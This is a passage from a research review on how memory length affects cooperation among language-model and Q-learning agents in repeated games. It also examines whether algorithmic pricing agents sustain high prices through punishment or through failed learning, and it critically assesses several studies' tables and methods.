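| 2 | 98% | 78% | 74% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 88% | 63% | 59% | 40% | 62% |
| 80 | 87% | 51% | 39% | 23% | 50% |

Agents with no memory mostly defected, as theory predicts. One or two rounds of memory raised cooperation steeply, but extending memory to 80 rounds undid about half of that gain. Cooperation was therefore lower with long memory than with short memory, but it was lower than with no memory in only five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

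### Where cooperation fell and where it held

The averages hide large differences between models and between games.

| Model and game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 99.1% | 92.1% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 82.8% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust | 100% | 50.8% | 47.0% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
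| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 90.0% | 82.6% | 71.3% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust | 21.8% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A memory of five rounds was enough to reduce GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the prisoner's dilemma when it remembered at least one round, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every memory length from 1 to 80 rounds.

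Liu and colleagues call 18 of the 28 combinations "cursed". In 15 of these, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, and in one of them, the trust game, cooperation fell by only three points.

In the traveller's dilemma, the cooperation rate overstates the damage because only naming the highest price, 5, counts as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate fell from 89% at two rounds to 8% at 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had mostly settled on a price of 4, which still gave them about two thirds of the gain over the competitive payoff of 2. Real sellers who did the same would still be charging well above the competitive price. GPT-OSS-120B's agents came close to competing, and their average payoff fell from 4.77 to 2.43.

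Results also varied widely between runs. With 40 visible rounds in the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The model would produce those figures if it cooperated throughout one of its three runs and almost never in the other two. Individual percentages are therefore unreliable, but the decline appears in too many models and games to be due to chance.

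### How a long record might trap agents

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a cooperative agent may occasionally defect. According to Liu and colleagues, the partner then retaliates, and both defections stay in the record until it no longer reaches back that far. As defections accumulate, the models come to treat defection as the normal pattern and continue it.

The agents' reasoning contains examples of this. In the trust game, a Gemma-3 agent with two visible rounds switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. In round 256 of a game with 80 visible rounds, an agent running the same model noted that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with 20 visible rounds planned to cooperate only after both other players had done so. If all three players follow that plan, none of them will ever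 cooperate.

The researchers also counted words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. Between 2 and 80 rounds, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 36 to 15 per 1,000 in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, while defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" fell from 14 to 13. The agents apparently thought less about what they could gain together, rather than becoming more suspicious.

However, agents that are stuck defecting have little cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The same problem affects a second measure, the share of forward-looking terms. At 80 rounds, this share averaged 0.50 in the combinations where cooperation held and 0.34 in the others. But the list of terms includes phrases about maintaining or continuing cooperation, which agents are more likely to use when they are already cooperating.

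### Replacing the record with an invented one

A long record might harm cooperation because of what it contains or because models handle long prompts badly. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The next table compares the results with those for real records.

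| Model | 80 real rounds | Only 2 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 70 invented, 10 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% | 46% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% | 71% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% | 33% | 29% |

All five models cooperated more with a record of 78 invented rounds than with a record of 80 real ones, so the content of the record matters and the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

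But the false records of cooperation must have encouraged the agents too, because all five cooperated more than agents that saw only two real rounds. If removing the old defections were the only effect, cooperation should have been about the same in both cases. Any agent that cooperates with cooperative partners would respond this way to the false records, so the test does not show that removing the old defections restored cooperation. Filling the older rounds with neutral text would show how much harm the real defections do by themselves.

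In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented records that mixed full cooperation with full defection, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative and 3% when they were mixed. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated in both cases.

### Pairing long memories with short ones

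In another trust game experiment, one agent saw two rounds and its partner saw 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less with all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, the short-memory agent cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%.

Both agents played the same game against each other, so this is good evidence that the longer record lowers cooperation. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had swapped the roles, because only one player in the trust game can gain by defecting against a cooperative partner, and player 1 always has the short memory in the published results.

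The three-player public goods game gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading from long-memory agents to the rest of the group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this description. Its overall cooperation fell from 47% to 28% when one of three short-memory agents was given a long memory, and to 16% when two were. With Llama-4-Scout, however, the same changes raised cooperation from 83% to 89% and then 90%. It fell to 46% only when all three agents had long memories.

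The researchers treat short memory as a useful form of forgiveness, but it may leave the forgiving agent worse off. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory played two with long memories, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%. At those rates, it earns about 0.86 per round, less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed, while the others earn about 1.19 each. A business that gave its agent a short memory could therefore lose money to rivals whose agents had long memories.

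### Answering without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment but told the agents to give only their move. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time, compared with 7% when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse because it lets the model list past defections and justify retaliating.

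That example is the most extreme, and the paper's other headline comparisons also use, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced that model's cooperation most. Averaged over all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 75% with two visible rounds to 60% with 80 when the models did not write out their reasoning, and from 77% to 50% when they did. More than half of the decline thus remained without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% to 2% without it. In some cases reasoning increased cooperation. With 80 visible rounds in the public goods game, Gemma-3 contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

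The agents that didn't reason seem to have cooperated partly out of habit. When the agents had no memory, they cooperated 52% of the time without reasoning and 23% with it. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that will remember nothing, so in this case the agents that reasoned were closer to playing the game correctly.

### Training a model to look ahead

For the last test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game, had another language model score how forward-looking each passage was, and trained Mistral on 1,751 of the highest-scoring passages. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in the games it had not been trained on, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and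 from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

This shows that a small amount of training can make a model cooperate despite a long record, and that the effect carries over to other games. But looking ahead may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues chose passages by their style and not by the move they led to, but 98% of the passages with the right style ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. They acknowledge that their method reduces this possibility but does not eliminate it.

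They argue that the model can't just have memorised the label of the cooperative move, because the labels differ between games. But in the published prompts, the cooperative move is called A0 in the training game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Only the traveller's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest price and therefore the least cooperative move, rules out a learned preference for that label. Cooperation rose there, but at some record lengths, between an eighth and a quarter of the runs collapsed into undercutting.

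Two agents that always cooperate would also score 100% against each other, but any partner could exploit them. The researchers would need to test the trained model against a partner that keeps defecting to rule this out, and they report no such test. Training on cooperative passages that do not look ahead would also help separate the two explanations.

### Neighbours who can move away

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, Nagoya University, 2026) reports an even sharper fall in cooperation with much shorter records. The researchers placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Closer neighbours affected an agent's payoff more, and agents could move towards partners they liked and away from others. Each agent also had random scores for five personality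 traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism.

The researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour an agent could see. They ran each setting ten times, for 500 steps.

| Past encounters visible | Cooperation | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Without a record of past encounters, the agents gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When they could see one past encounter, groups repeatedly formed and broke up. When they could see three, the agents scattered and defected.

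The Nagoya result looks like stronger support for the view that memory destroys cooperation, but the two experiments differ on where the harm begins. Remembering one round destroyed most of the cooperation in the Nagoya study, whereas it created most of the cooperation in the games of Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that agents in the Nagoya study always saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating. Even with no record of past rounds, they had about as much information as Liu's agents had with one round of memory, and they could respond by leaving.

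Personality also affected cooperation, with agreeable agents cooperating more and neurotic ones less. The prompt asked the agents to explain their decisions in terms of their personality, so part of the collapse may have come from asking them to play characters, including anxious ones.

The effect of memory also depended on the model. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, cooperation rose from 28% with no record to 77% with three past encounters. The researchers then scored the tone of the sentences in which agents mentioned the past. With longer records, Gemini's comments became more negative and Gemma's became less negative. This was already true in the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that alignment training may be one reason, but the models also differ in size, design and training data, and comparing two models can't separate these causes.

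### What people do with a short record

Liu and colleagues compare their results with those of *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the data exchange. Each student played each round with a random member of their group of eight. Before choosing, the student saw what the two of them had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings. Students couldn't tell who their partner was, so they couldn't add to this record from memory.

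Without a record, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest when two meetings were visible, at about 60% over the last 70 rounds, significantly higher than with none or four.

Between 70% and 80% of the students mostly cooperated with partners who had cooperated in at least half of the visible meetings. To explain the peak at two, Ma and colleagues proposed that the probability of one such student cooperating with another is

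(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L)

where L is the number of visible meetings and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. After a perfect record, this gives 70% for one meeting, 91% for two and 99% for four, because a longer run of cooperation makes people less tempted to betray it. If the partner cooperated only half the time, the probability is 80% for two meetings and 76% for four, because past defections weigh more heavily in a longer record. The formula fits the results well, but the researchers chose its two constants to match the cooperation rates they had observed, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

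The experiment supports the idea that a little memory can be better than more. It provides much less evidence about long memory, because no participant saw more than four meetings, and even with four, cooperation passed 50% by the end. The prisoner's dilemma is also the game in which most of the language models showed no decline.

### Stronger models and other kinds of memory

None of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested is close to today's strongest. The researchers suggest that more capable models can keep cooperating despite past defections, but their results only partly support this. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B did worse than the much smaller Mistral-7B in both the trust game and the public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated perfectly in some games, but its cooperation collapsed in another. It is therefore hard to predict how a stronger model would behave.

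Tewolde and colleagues tested several stronger models and found that repetition greatly increased cooperation. But their agents saw only the last three rounds, and the weaker models also did well with histories that short. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows what the stronger models would do with a record of 80 rounds.

Agents in commercial products also rarely rely on a complete transcript. They may summarise it, search it or keep notes, and any of these could remove or preserve old defections. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, provides some evidence on notes. It tested four models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers either left the record unchanged, removed the opponent's defections from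 it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds.

Cooperation did not recover in any of these cases, but there was little reason to expect it to, because the opponent kept defecting and the best response is to defect back. Cooperation also fell by about as much when the researchers did not alter the record.

When Monoli and colleagues removed the defections from the record, cooperation fell by 9 percentage points among agents that had been writing reflections on the game and by less than 1 point among those that had not. The researchers suggest that the reflections still gave agents reasons to defect after the evidence had gone. But reflections also went with a larger fall when the record was left unchanged, so they may have made agents more hostile in general. Either way, cleaning or shortening a transcript may achieve little if an agent's notes still describe its partner as a cheat.

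### Why theory allows both outcomes

These results are consistent with the folk theorems. An agent that remembers 80 rounds can ignore all but the last, so a longer memory never rules out cooperation that a shorter one could sustain. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, and memory length may affect whether the agents end up cooperating or defecting.

Suppose that each agent cooperates if its partner did so in at least half of the visible rounds, like most of the students. Two agents stuck in mutual defection can escape if one of them cooperates alone until it has filled half of its partner's record. That takes one round if the record covers two rounds and 40 if it covers 80. In the data exchange, each round of cooperating alone costs 1, and each later round of mutual cooperation gains 1. If the escape takes k rounds, it is worth attempting when

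δ^k > 1/2

At a δ of 0.99, an agent should be willing to cooperate alone for up to 68 rounds, so even the 40-round escape is worthwhile, but at 0.98 it is not. An agent therefore has to look far ahead and understand its partner's rule to see that the attempt is worthwhile. This fits the idea that agents get stuck because they follow past patterns instead of thinking about the future.

The same rule makes established cooperation more durable, because one accidental defection hardly changes a record of 80 rounds. For example, a Llama-4-Scout agent playing the traveller's dilemma gave 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation as a reason to continue. Long memory may therefore preserve whatever pattern the agents settle into early, which would explain why copies of the same model could cooperate throughout one run and almost never in the next.

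Agents that retaliate more harshly are less likely to settle into cooperation. Hishiki and colleagues cite a study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 behaved much like grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after the other player defects once. A longer record gives such an agent more chances to find a defection to punish.

Long records do not always stop sellers from colluding either. The GPT-4 pricing agents of Fish and colleagues saw the last 100 rounds and still kept prices high. A rival may not regard a price cut of a few cents as a betrayal, whereas every defection in a prisoner's dilemma is obvious. If long memory preserves early patterns, it would help sellers hold a high price they had already reached but make it harder to recover from an early price war.

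## Whether high prices need memory and punishment at all

Sellers that remember each other can hold a high price by punishing anyone who cuts it. But a seller may also keep its price high because it has never learned that cutting it would earn more. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and spurious if the price stays high only because the algorithms miss chances to earn more.

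Customers pay the same whether sellers are colluding or have failed to learn to compete, but the remedy differs. Deleting the sellers' record of each other's prices should end collusion, because they could no longer tell when to punish each other. It would not help if the sellers had failed to learn to compete.

### Sellers that stop experimenting too soon

A seller that learns by trial and error has to charge a price to find out how much it earns at that price. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies the two-seller market with only two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns 0.118.

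Suppose both sellers start with an estimate of zero for each price and happen to charge 1.93 in the first round. Their estimates for 1.93 rise above zero while those for 1.47 stay at zero. If they never experiment again, they charge 1.93 forever and never discover that undercutting would have earned 0.368.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck in this way without punishing anyone, even if they can see the last round's prices. The same argument applies to any profitable price, so early luck could also lock both sellers into 1.47. The proof doesn't show that this happens often, because it relies on runs in which every seller charges the same high price throughout the experimental phase. With 15 prices, two sellers choosing at random have a 1 in 225 chance of both picking a particular price in the first round alone.

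Sellers that run many experiments can still be misled if they run them at the same time. If both always try the same price together, 1.93 appears to earn 0.338 and 1.47 only 0.223. If they choose independently and at random, 1.93 earns 0.228 on average and 1.47 earns 0.295, so the lower price looks better. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied algorithms that test prices while ignoring their rivals' prices. Long-run prices were competitive when noise obscured the test results, but exceeded the competitive level and could reach the monopoly level when the results were clear.

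Chica and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin also attribute the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learning sellers to imperfect exploration. Simulations by den Boer and colleagues partly support this view. In 53% of 1,000 runs, the sellers ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other. The most common single outcome, in 41% of runs, was "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. After a price cut, both sellers charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one, so this strategy does involve punishment and forgiveness.

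Sellers that experimented for longer were more likely to learn a strategy with punishment, meaning either win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger.

| Rounds until random choices fall to 29% | Runs ending in a strategy with punishment |
|---|---|
| 123 | 1% |
| 1,231 | 16% |
| 12,309 | 46% |
| 123,086 | 54% |
| 1,230,860 | 55% |

Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in this market only when fewer than 29% of choices are random, which is one reason sellers take so long to learn it. The results support the critics' point that many high prices do not depend on punishment, but also show that more thorough learning can lead to punishment instead of competition. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

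### Learning only from the price charged

An ordinary Q-learning algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested such algorithms in a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one takes every customer. In some tests the sellers could not react to past prices, and in others they gave no weight to future profit. Punishment could not sustain a high price in either case, but Calvano and colleagues report that prices still settled well above cost.

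These algorithms started with very high estimates of what each price would earn. Each price earned less than its estimate, so the algorithm lowered that estimate and tried another price, until its estimates matched what it was earning.

For example, suppose each unit costs 1 and the sellers can charge 1.40 or 1.50. Each earns 0.25 if both charge 1.50 and 0.20 if both charge 1.40, while a seller that undercuts alone earns 0.40. Both start by estimating that either price will earn 1, care only about current profit, use a learning rate of 0.3 and happen to test the same prices at the same time. After they have tested 1.40 together eight times, their estimate for it is below 0.25. Their estimate for 1.50 stays above 0.25, so neither tries 1.40 again.

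A synchronous algorithm avoids this trap by updating every estimate in every round. When its rival charges 1.50, it calculates that 1.40 would have earned 0.40 and lowers its price. According to den Boer and colleagues, prices in the experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes were competitive when the algorithms learned this way. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) similarly concludes from theory that only the competitive outcome can last when sellers without memory update synchronously, even if they do not experiment.

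A synchronous seller has to know enough about demand to work out what other prices would have earned, and this extra knowledge does not rule out genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that synchronous algorithms still learned to collude when they could react to past prices and were patient enough, even though Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had programmed them to expect competitive behaviour from rivals.

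### Errors that keep two learners in step

Two algorithms can also mislead each other while they keep experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study a game in which Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and can invest it in a pool, which grows by a factor of g and is split equally between them. With g = 1.8, each ends up with 3.60 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

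Alice and Bob use Q-learning algorithms that keep no record of past moves and make one choice in ten at random. While both algorithms estimate a higher payoff from investing, each keeps its money only about once every 20 rounds. Keeping the money pays well, but the estimated payoff from keeping it rises slowly because the algorithm rarely updates that estimate.

Eventually one algorithm switches to keeping its money, and the other soon follows. Both now keep their money in about 19 rounds out of 20, so they quickly learn that keeping it earns little. They rarely update their estimates of what investing earns, which still reflect the time when both invested. Investing looks better again, so both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the algorithms' errors "spontaneous coupling".

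They analysed a continuous-time approximation in which both algorithms start with the same estimates. Depending on those estimates, cooperation can last if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8, the limit is two thirds. If one choice in ten is random, the formula implies that the algorithms prefer to invest about 99% of the time.

Simulations in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also produced coupling at moderate rates of random choice and none at high rates. But they produced none when g was below 1.4, whereas the formula allows coupling at g = 1.3, for example, if fewer than 27% of choices are random. The formula may therefore overstate how easily coupling arises. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that coupling disappears if the algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed.

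### High prices without threats or mistakes

In each of these cases, at least one seller could earn more by changing its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can also arise when neither seller is making a mistake or threatening the other. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers this research for a general audience.

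One of their sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price, chosen in hindsight, in every round. If a seller earned 30 over 100 rounds and the best single price, 0.60, would have earned 36, its regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below over time, whatever the rival does.

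Some researchers have proposed a stricter version, no swap regret, as a test of whether a pricing algorithm is competitive. It also requires that the seller couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If both sellers meet this standard, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the same happens if both sellers use one of several common no-regret algorithms.

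The result changes if only one seller uses such an algorithm. Suppose a single buyer will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. The sellers have no costs, so the competitive price is close to zero. The second seller ignores its rival and draws its price at random in each round. For any p that is at least c and below 1, it charges more than p with probability c/p, and it charges exactly 1 with probability c.

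If the learner charges p, it wins the sale with probability c/p and earns c on average. It earns the same at any price in the range, so a slight adjustment to the second seller's distribution is enough to make a price near 1 its best choice. The second seller then wins whenever it charges less than that, and earns about

c × ln(1/c)

This is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37 per round, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same values numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their proofs guarantee much less, only about 1% of monopoly revenue for the second seller.

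If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching algorithms. The two algorithms are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, even though the second seller never reacts and so can't threaten anyone. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not prevent this outcome.

The learner still needs some memory. A seller that had no memory and always charged 0.98 would lose every sale to a rival charging 0.97. If the second seller regularly charged less than the learner, the learner would learn this and lower its own price. This gives the second seller a reason not to undercut too aggressively, even though nobody designed the learner's response as a punishment.

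### The same algorithm with and without memory

Removing memory is the most direct way to test whether it matters. Calvano and colleagues (2023) removed it in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. They compared algorithms that experimented at random with algorithms that relied on high starting estimates, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. Lambin's *Less than meets the eye* (2024) tested a version of Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment without memory.

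| Experiment | No memory of prices | Memory of the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, 2019 | Δ of 0.10 to 0.20 | Δ of 0.80 |
| Calvano and colleagues, 2023, random experiments | Competitive, usually about 1.07 | Over 80% of monopoly profit if patient |
| Calvano and colleagues, 2023, high starting estimates | Well above cost | High even with δ near 0 |
| Lambin, 2024 | Above the competitive level | Above the competitive level |

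Removing memory made the sellers compete when their algorithm experimented at random, but not when it started with high estimates. Whether they compete therefore depends on how the algorithm learns as well as on what it remembers.

Lambin's result contradicts the claim that high prices in the 2020 experiment depended on memory. Lambin argues that each algorithm first estimates how profitable its prices are while its rival is also experimenting, and that these estimates persist after both stop experimenting. Each may then fail to discover that it would gain by cutting its price alone. The disagreement may be partly one of degree, because the sellers without memory in the 2019 working paper also earned slightly more than the competitive profit.

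Removing memory also changes how well the algorithm learns. With one row of estimates instead of 225, a seller without memory updates each estimate 225 times as often. If prices were high because the sellers had learned too little, removing memory could lower them simply by giving each estimate more updates. A better test would keep the larger table but replace the last round's prices with a random number from 1 to 225. The sellers would then have as many estimates to learn but no way to react to each other.

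Some evidence suggests that inexperience was not the main cause of the high prices. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to experiment and a lower learning rate in the 2020 study, the sellers' profits rose. If the sellers were charging high prices only because they had not discovered the benefits of undercutting, more time to experiment should have lowered prices.

### What a forced price cut can show

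Defenders of the punishment explanation point out that Calvano and colleagues saw rivals respond to a forced price cut and then gradually return to the high price. This shows that the learned strategies made cutting unprofitable, but not that the response was the reason prices were high. Lambin argues that both the high prices and the apparent punishments result from how the algorithms learn together, and that neither causes the other.

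den Boer and colleagues also argue that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same price pattern. For example, a forced cut may take the sellers to a pair of prices they have rarely seen since the early random phase. Their estimates there may still assume a rival that chooses at random, and the best price against such a rival is 1.58. Both sellers would then drop to about that price before working their way back up. In the 2020 experiment, rivals typically dropped to 1.54, only one step lower on the list of available prices.

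One weakness of this explanation is that outdated estimates should lead to costly mistakes, but in rarely visited situations the sellers in the 2020 experiment lost less than 2% on average compared with the best possible response. Still, their strategies almost never formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, so their threats were not fully credible in the sense that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes.

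Forced price cuts can still help distinguish the explanations. In the 2023 study, algorithms that had experimented at random punished the cuts, but algorithms with high starting estimates did not if they had no memory or a δ near zero. Forcing a price rise would also help, since Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms punish rises too. Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes rises, but they agree that it is puzzling for algorithms to learn this by trial and error.

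### Whether patience matters

If punishment sustains high prices, they should fall when sellers care less about the future. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in algorithms that experimented at random, which priced competitively when δ (the weight on future profits) was low and charged more as it rose. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The Q-learning algorithms in that study tended to cooperate less than people did, particularly when cooperation was risky or against the players' interests.

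This is evidence against linked errors as the explanation for those high prices, because δ does not appear in Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on random choices. It is weaker evidence against learning failures in general, because in Q-learning δ also affects how long errors last. With a learning rate of 0.15, an error in the estimate for a seller's usual price takes about 92 updates to halve at a δ of 0.95, but only seven at 0.35. Patient sellers may therefore charge more partly because they correct early mistakes more slowly.

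Researchers could separate these effects by varying the discount factor δ for sellers without memory. Such sellers can't punish each other, so any change in their prices would have to come from learning. Lambin reports that seemingly collusive prices can emerge even among sellers that care only about current profit, which suggests that such prices don't always require patience.

### Language models that rarely retaliate

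Language models don't start with a table of estimates, but they too can keep prices high without much punishment. Lee ran markets in which four copies of the same small model competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each model. The average collusion index Δ was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Every Claude seller opened at 2.50 and every Gemini seller at 3.00, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers had no record of their rivals yet, so these prices must have come from the models' training and instructions. Prices then fell for up to about 30 rounds, after which they mostly stopped changing.

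Lee also recorded what a seller did when a rival started undercutting it by at least a cent, both in these markets and in markets with mixed models.

| Model | Cut its price next round, rounds 2–30 | Cut its price next round, rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23% | 30% |

Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini sellers did not retaliate against about four out of five undercuts. This makes it less likely that regular retaliation was keeping prices high. But the undercuts arose naturally and could be very small, so the sellers might still have punished a larger cut. Early retaliation may also have discouraged later undercuts.

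In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned 0.034 per round. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, roughly 16 times as much. The agents described their position as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had apparently failed to test a better price, much like a Q-learning seller that stops experimenting too soon. Fear of a return to competition can't explain why they stayed at 3.00, because even the competitive profit of 0.0815 was more than twice what they were earning.

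Language models may also avoid price cuts because they predict that a cut could start a price war, as Fish and colleagues' test with inserted plans suggests. That prediction can keep prices high even if no rival would retaliate.

### Which tests separate the explanations

The next table compares the main predictions with the results so far.

| Test | Prediction if punishment matters | Prediction if sellers have failed to learn | Q-learning sellers | Language-model sellers |
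|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove price history | Prices become competitive | Prices stay high | Both results, depending on the study and how sellers experiment | Fish, Lin, Tian and Lee and their colleagues left the history in place |
| Force a price cut | Rivals retaliate, making the cut unprofitable | No consistent retaliation | Retaliation after random experiments, none in some other settings | Lee observed natural undercuts, and most later ones drew no price cut |
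| Lower the discount factor | Prices fall | Prices change little | Prices fell after random experiments but stayed high with high starting estimates | Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profit, and prices barely changed |

Researchers can also replace a seller's rival, since a strategy that relies on one rival's learned reactions may fail against another. No single test is decisive, but the evidence for the punishment explanation is strongest when removing memory lowers prices, forced price cuts lead to costly retaliation, and impatient sellers compete. The Q-learning algorithms that experimented at random in the 2023 study passed all three tests, although the objections about learning still apply.

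The closest direct test of memory in language models used social dilemmas, not pricing. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a single round of history raised cooperation steeply, but a pricing agent might keep its price high without any history. In a pricing test with known demand, researchers would have to hide each seller's own past sales as well as its rivals' past prices, because a seller could infer a rival's price cut from its own sales. They could then force one seller to cut its price sharply.

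### When deleting memory would not help

If sellers are not using their memory to punish each other, deleting it will not restore competition. Q-learning sellers that rarely test lower prices need to experiment more or calculate what other prices would have earned. Language models that start at a price of 3.00 would still do so with an empty record.

Sellers have an incentive to correct some of these failures, because they could earn more by undercutting. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit seemingly collusive ones, and they argue that better software may therefore reduce the problem. Self-interest would not end genuine collusion, because a seller that undercuts loses more in the price war that follows than it gains. It would not end the equilibrium found by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues either, because neither seller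 can gain much by changing its algorithm.

Deleting memory could even weaken competition. A seller can use its rivals' past prices to decide when to punish them, but also to work out how many customers it would have won by charging less. Without those prices, the seller may take longer to discover that undercutting is profitable.

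## Whether collusion survives new partners, mixed models and lost incentives

Most experiments on collusion keep the same agents in the same market, whereas real businesses replace their software, meet new rivals and change what they reward. If learned collusion depends on stable conditions, such changes may end it without a regulator acting. But if the agents' memory carries it into new conditions, removing the original cause may not end it.

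### Q-learning sellers with a new rival

A Q-learning seller learns its reply to each pair of prices by playing against one rival, and those replies may not suit another. Suppose one seller normally charges 1.78 and its new rival normally charges 1.70. In the first seller's old market, a rival charging 1.70 had cut its price, so the first seller lowers its own. The new rival responds to that as a cut too, and both prices fall.

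In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn tested algorithms that had learned to collude in new environments. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended towards the competitive level. Algorithms that kept learning restored collusion, but only for their current environment, so the next change would disrupt it again.

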